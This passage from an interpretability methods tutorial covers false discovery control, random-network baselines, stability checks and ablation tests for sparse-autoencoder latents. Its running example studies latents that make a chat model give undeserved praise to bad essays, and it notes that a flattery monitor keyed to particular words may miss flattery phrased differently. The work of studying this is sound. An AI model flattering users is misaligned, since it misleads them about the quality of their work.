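In the five-laboratory example, the FDP for BH had a standard deviation of 0.28 among the non-empty lists. If it varies as much here, the standard error of the estimated FDR is about 1.3 percentage points. At five seconds per fit, the 12,000 fits would take about 17 hours. Publishing the table, the seeds and the list of planted latents would let others reproduce the result exactly.

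The correlations from step 4 help explain a high FDR. If most of the false selections are strongly correlated with planted latents, leakage is the likely cause, and grouping the latents may help. If they are unrelated to the planted latents, the penalties are probably too low for the number of real effects, or the noise estimate is too small.

A useful variation is to delete a planted latent's column before running the screen, which recreates the missing-feature problem. Suppose the deleted latent has an effect of 9.1 and a null neighbour has a correlation of 0.6 with it. The neighbour's expected score is 5.5, so it exceeds SLOPE's top penalty of 4.67 about 79% of the time. This test measures how often the screen attributes one latent's effect to another, which the FDR does not count.

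All these simulations assume that the latents are the right variables. A researcher can test that assumption by generating artificial activations from known features and making the outcome depend on one of those features instead of on a latent. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, when all 3,200 features were equally common, one standard SAE design learned directions close to only three of them, although it explained about 67% of the variance. Another design recovered 99.9% of the features. If an outcome depended on one of the features that the first SAE missed, a screen of its latents could still find real associations, but no latent would match the feature responsible.

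### Comparing with a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found correlations with sentiment in a random version of BERT, a language model from 2018. The paper deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and these weak correlations would probably not be significant after BH correction. Results that beat chance by a wide margin but do not beat a random network are a harder problem.

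To detect them, the paper proposes running the same analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network. If $T$ is a measure of success, such as a classifier's accuracy on held-out sentences, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The paper applied this test to three existing kinds of finding:

| Task | Compared with chance | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
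| Sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences, from BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is significantly better, though later layers come closer |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences, from BERT | Strong results, best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Locations of places, from Pythia-160M | Even the word embeddings do much better | The final layers are clearly better |

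The sentiment result matters most because it uses the same kind of data as the running example. It does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer had to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, no layer could pass unless the test used at least 239 random networks.

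A random network's activations can correlate with sentiment because the network still turns different words into different activations. Suppose positive reviews contain "great" more often and negative ones contain "awful" more often. A sentence's average activation depends on how often each word appears, so the averages along some directions will differ between positive and negative reviews. The difference is real and would appear again in new reviews. If a direction's true correlation with sentiment is 0.08, its expected z-score is about 1.4 with 300 sentences and 5.1 with 4,096. The second value is above SLOPE's top penalty. BH, SLOPE and Bonferroni limit findings that arise by chance, so none of them can be expected to remove a real correlation like this one.

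SAEs can make such associations easier to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each sampled latent, then measured how well the description predicted where the latent was active. The random copies often scored close to the trained models, especially at larger sizes. When every occurrence of a word got a new random embedding, so that the network could no longer recognise words, scores fell to near chance.

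Latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A latent for "awful" could easily pass a sentiment screen, even if it came from a random network. Heap and colleagues offer a simple model of why such latents exist. If the input is a combination of rarely active features, $x=Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$, a combination of the same features in new directions. An SAE can therefore find structure that came entirely from the text.

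Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model, and individual latents still predicted concepts nearly as well. They suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Multiple-testing methods don't address this kind of chance, because a random direction that happens to point towards a concept will still do so on new prompts, which makes the association real.

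For a SLOPE screen, the researcher would randomise the model, train a new SAE on its activations, and screen the new latents with the same prompts and outcomes. If the outcome is the model's own behaviour, the researcher should keep the trained model's outcomes, since a random network produces gibberish. The random network's latents have no counterparts in the original dictionary, so the researcher can compare the two lists of selected latents only as wholes. Useful measures are the number of selected latents and how well they predict the outcome on held-out prompts. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on a single GPU to train one SAE for the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, so training 20 would take about ten days.

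The best baseline depends on the claim. Randomising every weight measures what training adds overall. Keeping the trained word embeddings and randomising the rest, as in the location task, measures what training the later layers adds. This is often the better comparison for sentiment because trained embeddings may already separate "great" from "awful". *PhysSAE* also used networks trained on other equations to check whether a finding was specific to the task. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) calls random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". These models still contain information about the text, so a latent that fails to beat one is not necessarily null. For example, a latent might simply detect the word "awful", and the trained model may well use it.

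### Splitting the prompts

A researcher can also use sample splitting, described earlier as a way to select latents, to check the latents SLOPE selects. The researcher runs SLOPE on half the prompts, then uses ordinary regression on the other half to estimate the selected latents' coefficients.

The estimates will usually shrink on new data, even for real effects. Suppose a latent's expected z-score is 3.5 and the cut-off is 4.67. In the samples where it passes, its score averages about 5.2, but on a new sample of the same size it averages 3.5. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a similar fall. Its scores measure how well a written description predicts when a model weight matters, and those that were high by luck fell back towards the chance level on new text.

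Sign changes are more informative than shrinkage. A null latent's coefficient on the second half is equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half of the null latents on the list will change sign. Real effects strong enough for SLOPE to select will rarely change sign, so twice the number of sign changes is a rough estimate of the number of false selections. If three of 40 selected latents change sign, about six are probably null, which is an FDP of about 15%.

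Splitting the prompts catches leakage if the relevant latent is also on the list, because the ordinary regression does not shrink that latent's effect. It does not catch a latent that stands in for a missing feature, because that association is present in both halves. Splitting also reduces power. A latent with an expected z-score of 6 on all the prompts has an expected z-score of only 4.2 on half of them.

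### Repeating the screen

Different splits may give different lists. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this instability for circuits, using three small language models and three simple language tasks. They compared lists of connections with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. The average was 0.56 when they resampled the prompts with replacement (a bootstrap), 0.79 with new data and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 over 100 or more bootstrap samples for calling a circuit stable. Two lists of 40 latents would share about 29 at an index of 0.56 and about 36 at 0.8.

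That threshold should not be used unchanged with SLOPE. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others, so it counts some errors more than once. This doubles the variance of a null latent's score across bootstrap samples, if each is drawn from a fresh set of prompts. With 32,768 independent null latents, an average of about 30 would then exceed SLOPE's top penalty, compared with 0.1 without the bootstrap. Drawing random halves of the prompts without repeats avoids this problem. The researcher can run SLOPE on 100 halves and report how often it selects each latent, which is called stability selection.

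Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a similar frequency, the share of 500 bootstrap samples in which each latent ranked among the top 50. This frequency is harder to interpret because every sample has a top 50, even if no latent is related to the behaviour.

Low stability does not always mean that a finding is false. If two latents are near-duplicates, a method may select one in half the runs and the other in the rest, so each has a frequency of 50% even though one of the two is selected every time. Calculating frequencies for groups of correlated latents as well helps to identify these cases. High stability does not prove that an attribution is correct either, because SLOPE may select latent B in every half-sample if B stands in for a missing feature. Random halves also share any peculiarities of the original prompt collection, so the researcher should repeat the screen on prompts written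 by someone else or taken from a different source.

Repeating the screen with an SAE trained from another seed requires matching the latents first. Since SLOPE uses activations, it is natural to match each original latent with the new one whose activations on the same prompts correlate most strongly with its own. Many latents have no close match, whether or not they are related to the behaviour, so low overlap between the latents selected in the two runs may be due more to the dictionaries than to the screen. Comparing the two selections' predictions on held-out prompts helps distinguish these cases. If the predictions agree closely but the latents do not match, the finding probably applies to a region of activation space rather than a single latent.

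### Signs of a failed screen

| What the researcher sees | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Far more than 10% of label shuffles select something | Preselection used the outcome, the noise estimate is too low, or the latents and the behaviour are too rare |
| Shuffling single rows gives few selections, but shuffling whole prompts or templates gives many | Rows from the same prompt or template are dependent |
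| Shuffles look fine, but planted effects bring in their null neighbours | Shrinkage leaks real effects into correlated latents |
| False selections grow with the number of planted effects and are unrelated to them | The penalties are too low for that many relevant latents |
| The screen misses most planted effects | There are too few prompts, or the effects are too weak |
| A random network gives a list that predicts the outcome equally well | The wording of the prompts is enough to predict the outcome |
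| Many coefficients change sign on held-out prompts | The list contains many null latents |
| Different members of the same groups appear in each half-sample | The latents are near-duplicates |
| Half-samples agree, but a new prompt collection gives a different list | The associations are specific to the original prompts |
| Another SAE seed gives different latents but similar predictions | The dictionaries divide the same information differently |

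## Testing selected features for confounds and causal effects

A screen can pass every calibration check and still lead to a wrong attribution. A selected latent may respond to a phrase that usually accompanies the behaviour, or it may carry information about the behaviour that the model never uses. In both cases the association is real, so selecting the latent does not count as a false discovery. Researchers have to change the model's input text or activations to find these errors.

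### Reasoning features that respond to stock phrases

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined latents of a kind that earlier studies had interpreted as reasoning features. They ran 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 passages of ordinary web text through a model and recorded each latent's highest activation on each passage. They selected the 100 latents whose highest activations had the largest standardised difference between the two groups. They did this in 22 configurations, covering six language models, several layers, two collections of reasoning text and a few ranking scores.

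In the first test, the researchers inserted a few of the words that activated each latent most into the web text, typically three words in a 64-token passage. In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active. Some of these increases were small, and the range falls to 29% to 75% if we count only increases of at least half a standard deviation. The researchers compared the altered passages with the originals, not with passages that contained random insertions, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the text.

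The second test covered up to 20 of the remaining latents in each configuration. The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote a hypothesis about what each latent detected, along with two kinds of counterexample. The first kind contained no reasoning but activated the latent to more than half its maximum on the reasoning passages. The second kind paraphrased a reasoning passage, keeping its meaning but bringing the activation below 5% of that maximum. One latent in Gemma 3 4B responded to explanations of how to approach a question, but also to advice that hikers "first need to" cross a ridge. Another responded to instructions for packing china plates separately.

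None of the 248 latents in this second test met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. No latent passed in any other configuration either, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test is. A language model with ten rounds to search for exceptions might find some for almost any latent. Running the same search on a few latents whose meaning is well established would help settle this.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents that researchers select by comparing activations. Their results do not rule out latents that respond to both stock phrases and reasoning, or reasoning that many latents represent together. When they amplified three latents, accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks stayed the same or fell, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. This experiment is weak evidence about what the latents represent, because the edit added twice the latent's maximum activation and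 may have disrupted the model.

They also offer a theoretical reason why SAEs might learn such latents. In their simplified model, a reasoning passage has the activation

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is random variation spread over many other directions. A sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every coefficient and sets the small ones to zero. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the variation covers 100 directions, and the penalty subtracts 0.2. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. Each of the other coefficients has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so most become zero, and only about 1% of their combined squared size remains. The code keeps the cue and loses almost everything else about the reasoning. Real SAE training is more complicated, so this explains how the problem could arise but does not prove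 that it caused the experimental results.

### Errors that more data cannot fix

These latents had already passed a Bonferroni correction at the 1% level. The average standardised difference in the main configurations ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, which corresponds to z-scores of about 15 to 23 with 1,000 passages in each group. A typical latent would have passed even at a significance level of one in a billion, and more passages would have raised its z-score.

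SLOPE would not necessarily remove such latents. If the outcome is whether a passage comes from the reasoning collection, a latent for "therefore" may help predict it even after the regression accounts for all the other latents. Its true coefficient is then nonzero, so selecting it is correct. Researchers can partly address this by adding an unpenalised column that counts the word "therefore". A latent that only detects the word should then have a coefficient near zero. This works only for confounds that the researchers have thought of.

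| Cause of the wrong attribution | Do more prompts help? | Does a smaller $q$ help? | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent matches the behaviour by chance | Yes | Yes | Held-out prompts |
| Shrinkage leaks a strong effect into a correlated latent | Little | Little | Ordinary regression on held-out prompts |
| The latent stands in for a feature missing from the table | No, they make selection more likely | No | Interventions |
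| The latent responds to a phrase that accompanies the behaviour | No, they make selection more likely | No | Inserted words and paraphrases |
| The latent carries information that the model does not use | No | No | Interventions |

### Why a coefficient does not determine an intervention's effect

Suppose two activations are equal on every prompt. In one model, the output equals the first activation, and in another it equals the second. Both models produce the same table of activations and outputs, so any statistic calculated from the table is the same for both. But adding 1 to the first activation raises the output by 1 in the first model and has no effect in the second.

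Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which they do not vary across the prompts, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. This was nearly always the case in their experiments, partly because they compared prompts in groups of at most 11. Larger tables can still have this problem, because a layer with 512 dimensions has 10,240 activations on a 20-token prompt, and these can vary in at most 4,095 independent directions across 4,096 prompts.

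A researcher who has access to the model can get the missing information from its gradients. Let $H$ be the activations, $F(H)$ the output and $\Delta(H)$ the edit. Guo and colleagues define the edit's intervention attribution as

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb E\big[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\big].$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ is how much the output changes per unit of a very small change in each activation. Multiplying the gradient by the edit and averaging over prompts gives a first-order estimate of the edit's effect. One backward pass per prompt is enough to estimate this effect for every latent.

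They compare this with the effect a linear regression predicts, which is the regression slope times the average edit. The difference between the two has exactly three parts, and each row of the table isolates one.

| Source of the difference | Example | Regression's prediction | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature (the "Stein residual") | The activation is −1 or 1, the output is its cube, and the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
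| Correlated activations (the "omitted-variable term") | Two activations are always equal, the output is the second, and the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Larger edits where the model is more sensitive (the "edit-gradient covariance") | The activation is 0 or 2, the output is a quarter of its square, and the edit sets the activation to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The last example also shows a weakness of gradients. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 1 on half the prompts and by 0 on the rest, so the average effect is −0.5. The regression happens to give this value, but the gradient overstates the effect because the slope falls as the activation approaches zero, so researchers still need to carry out the intervention.

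### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a public SAE. The eleven tasks included recalling capital cities, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure effects. To select latents, they combined BH at 5% with an importance score that accounts for correlations between latents.

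In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked of the 39 latents selected for this task raised the probability to 35.3%. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 40.3%, although that edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it is only an illustration.

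Overall, ablating a selected latent had an estimated first-order effect of at most a thousandth of a standard deviation in the outcome in 208 of 756 cases (28%). For steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction, the median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the regression coefficient. Small groups of prompts make the coefficients noisy, but in simulations noise alone did not produce ratios this low. Noise did produce at least as many disagreements in sign as the researchers observed overall, so those disagreements are weaker evidence.

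They then ablated the latents one at a time. The gradient predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, depending on the model. The regression did so in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. This is mostly because the regression used only the last position in the prompt, while the ablation affected every position after the first. If a latent was inactive at the last position, the regression predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong.

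A regression on activations averaged over positions is a fairer comparison. It rarely predicted exactly zero, but the sign of its prediction still disagreed with the first-order effect in 16% to 54% of cases. This weakens the case against regression but doesn't eliminate it.

Gradient attributions also become less reliable as interventions get stronger. When the researchers added a latent's decoder direction at its maximum observed activation, the attribution usually still predicted the effect well. At five times that strength, the attribution was off by more than half its size for most of the selected latents.

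### What this means for SLOPE

Guo and colleagues did not test SLOPE, but their first result applies to it because SLOPE calculates its coefficients from the activations and outcomes alone. Their exact three-part formula applies only to least-squares regression on linear readings of the activations, so it covers refitted SLOPE coefficients for directions but not for SAE latents, whose activations are nonlinear.

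SLOPE's regression includes many correlated features at once, which should reduce one source of error but does not eliminate it. SLOPE splits a coefficient equally between identical columns, so in the table's example of two equal activations, it predicts an effect of about 0.5 when the true effect is zero. Features missing from the table, activations at other positions and curvature can cause further errors.

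Guo and colleagues' comparison of selection methods is somewhat more encouraging. They ablated sets of up to ten latents on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the sets they chose by attribution had larger effects than those they chose by correlation, rank tests or single-latent regression coefficients. This is unsurprising, because they chose the attribution sets to maximise that kind of effect. Attribution's advantage over the importance score that accounts for correlations was smaller and could have been due to the choice of tasks. An observational method can therefore find influential latents, even though its scores do not measure their influence.

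### The case for screening first

Guo and colleagues themselves consider observational scores useful for finding candidates. Suppose a researcher ablates each latent on 1,000 prompts and samples ten answers per prompt. Testing 40 latents takes 400,000 answers, while testing 32,768 takes about 328 million. Gradient methods need much less computation, but they require a differentiable output, such as the log-probability of a supplied answer. Whether a freely written answer flatters the user is not differentiable.

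Screening also reduces the multiple-testing problem, which interventions alone do not solve, as Enkhbayar notes. With 32,768 ablation tests, the Bonferroni cut-off at 5% is about 4.8 standard errors. With 40 tests it is about 3.2, so detecting the same effect takes fewer than half as many prompts.

Some uses of a latent do not require it to have a causal effect. A monitor that flags flattering answers can use a latent that tracks flattery without causing it, as long as the association holds in the answers being monitored. But a latent that responds mainly to words such as "brilliant" may stop working when the model flatters in other words, so paraphrase tests matter even for a monitor that does not need ablations.

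### A two-stage protocol

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* is a useful precedent. It applies fixed rules at each stage and tests interventions in both directions, by removing a feature to see whether the output depends on it and by adding the feature to see whether the output moves as expected. For a SLOPE screen, a similar protocol could look like this:

1. Divide the prompts in two, keeping all the prompts from a template together. Decide on the outcome, the intervention and the smallest effect worth reporting.
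2. Run SLOPE on the first half. Use the same half to group correlated latents and to find the words that activate each one most.
3. Insert those words into neutral text, and insert random words into the same text as a control. Paraphrase examples of the behaviour to remove the words.
4. On the second half, ablate every selected latent and every group. Also ablate some unselected latents that are active about as often and produce edits of similar size.
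5. Correct for all the intervention tests, including those for groups.

As with any sample splitting, a poor first stage wastes tests and misses relevant latents, but it does not make the second-stage tests invalid.

A small confound test can miss a large response, so a non-significant result is not enough for a latent to pass. The researcher could pass a latent only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its response to inserted words is below, for example, a fifth of its response to the behaviour itself. The intervals should be adjusted for the number of latents tested.

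Ablation code also needs testing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes 37 tests, some on tiny constructed cases that one can solve by hand. For example, the measured effect of ablating a latent that never fires must be exactly zero.

### Checking the results early

Interventions take a lot of compute, so researchers often check the results as they arrive and stop once they seem clear. Stopping this way invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. If a researcher checks a 95% interval after each of ten equal batches, the chance that it excludes the true value at least once is about 19%.

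Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that all contain the true value at the same time with probability at least $1-\delta$. The researcher can therefore stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple version takes the average after $n$ tests and adds and subtracts

$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2}.$$

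The values $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$ over all possible stopping points, so the chance of an error at any of them is at most $\delta$. After 1,000 tests at the 95% level, the interval extends 0.095 on each side, compared with 0.043 for a sample size fixed in advance.

A more complicated version of the interval, which Asiaee calls a betting sequence, becomes narrower when the scores vary little. In tests of circuits in GPT-2 Small, the simple intervals extended about 0.07 on each side after 2,000 prompts, and the betting intervals about 0.005. For a circuit of 13 attention heads, the betting version needed 102 prompts, and the simple version 1,875, to establish that restoring the heads' normal activations recovered at least 90% of the behaviour.

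To test $K$ latents, Asiaee suggests using $\delta/K$ for each, or a method that controls the FDR under repeated checking. Asiaee also points out that confidence sequences measure uncertainty about a chosen score and do not show that the score captures the right mechanism. If the prompts contain a confound, a confidence sequence will precisely estimate a score that does not capture that mechanism.

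### When ablating one feature changes nothing

A feature can be involved in a behaviour even if ablating it alone has no effect. Suppose a model flatters the user whenever the combined activation of two latents is at least 1, and each has an activation of 1. Ablating either one leaves the total at 1, so the flattery stops only if both are ablated. The gradient is also zero, because a small change to either activation doesn't change the behaviour.

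*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of components behind a behaviour can vary between similar models. It examines ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. In one run, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task, while in another the smallest sufficient set had five heads. The two models were 99% and 97% accurate, so the difference was hard to see from their behaviour.

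The researcher should therefore ablate groups as well as single latents. SLOPE helps because it tends to select correlated latents together, which keeps possible substitutes on the list. Some substitutes may still be missing, because a latent that becomes active only after the ablation would look irrelevant in the original table. Information about the behaviour may also remain in the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. As a further check, the researcher can add a latent's direction on prompts without the behaviour. In the two-latent example, activating either latent alone would cause flattery.

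Searching freely for a group of latents that works creates a new multiple-testing problem, because forty latents form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. He et al. tested claims about the size of the smallest sufficient set that were false but close to the threshold. They accepted these claims 38% of the time when they measured every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and needed only one set to pass. Choosing the groups before seeing the second half of the prompts avoids this kind of search.

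### From 40 selected latents to a claim

Suppose a researcher wants to know which latents make a chat model praise bad essays. For each prompt, the outcome is the share of ten sampled answers that contain undeserved praise. SLOPE selects 40 latents using the first half of the prompts, and the researcher defines six groups of correlated latents among them. The researcher then runs 46 intervention tests, one for each latent and group, all on the same 1,000 prompts from the second half. The smallest effect worth reporting is a drop of 2 percentage points.

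If the change per prompt has a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 0.95 points. With a Bonferroni correction for 46 tests, each interval extends about 3.1 points on each side, so the researcher can conclude that the true drop is more than 2 points only if the estimated drop exceeds 5.1. The researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance, so ordinary intervals are enough.

Suppose 20 latents respond to their favourite words in neutral text, and another nine become inactive when the researcher paraphrases the praise. The other 11 pass both confound tests. The single-latent ablations then give these results:

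| | Drop of more than 2 points established | Not established |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both confound tests | 5 | 6 |
| Fails a confound test | 4 | 25 |

The five latents in the top left have the strongest support. The four below them are also involved in the behaviour, but "flattery" is the wrong label for them. One of these might represent the word "brilliant", which the model uses when it flatters. The six in the top right could be useful for monitoring.

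For the 31 latents in the right-hand column, the researcher can report only that the tests did not establish a sufficiently large effect from ablating each one alone. Three of these latents belong to the same group. Ablating any one of the three changes the share of flattering answers by less than 1 point, but ablating all three together lowers it by 12 points, with an interval from 8.9 to 15.1. The researcher should attribute this effect to the group.

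For one of the five best-supported latents, the researcher might write: "On requests for feedback on bad essays, setting latent 5107 to zero throughout the answer lowered the share of answers with undeserved praise by 9 percentage points (95% interval 5.9 to 12.1, corrected for 46 tests). Ablating comparable unselected latents lowered it by 0.4 points on average. The latent stayed active when we reworded the praise, and responded only weakly when its most activating words appeared in neutral text." This claim is narrower than calling latent 5107 "the flattery feature". The researcher specifies the prompts, the intervention and the size of the effect, and makes no claim about how the model flatters users in other situations.
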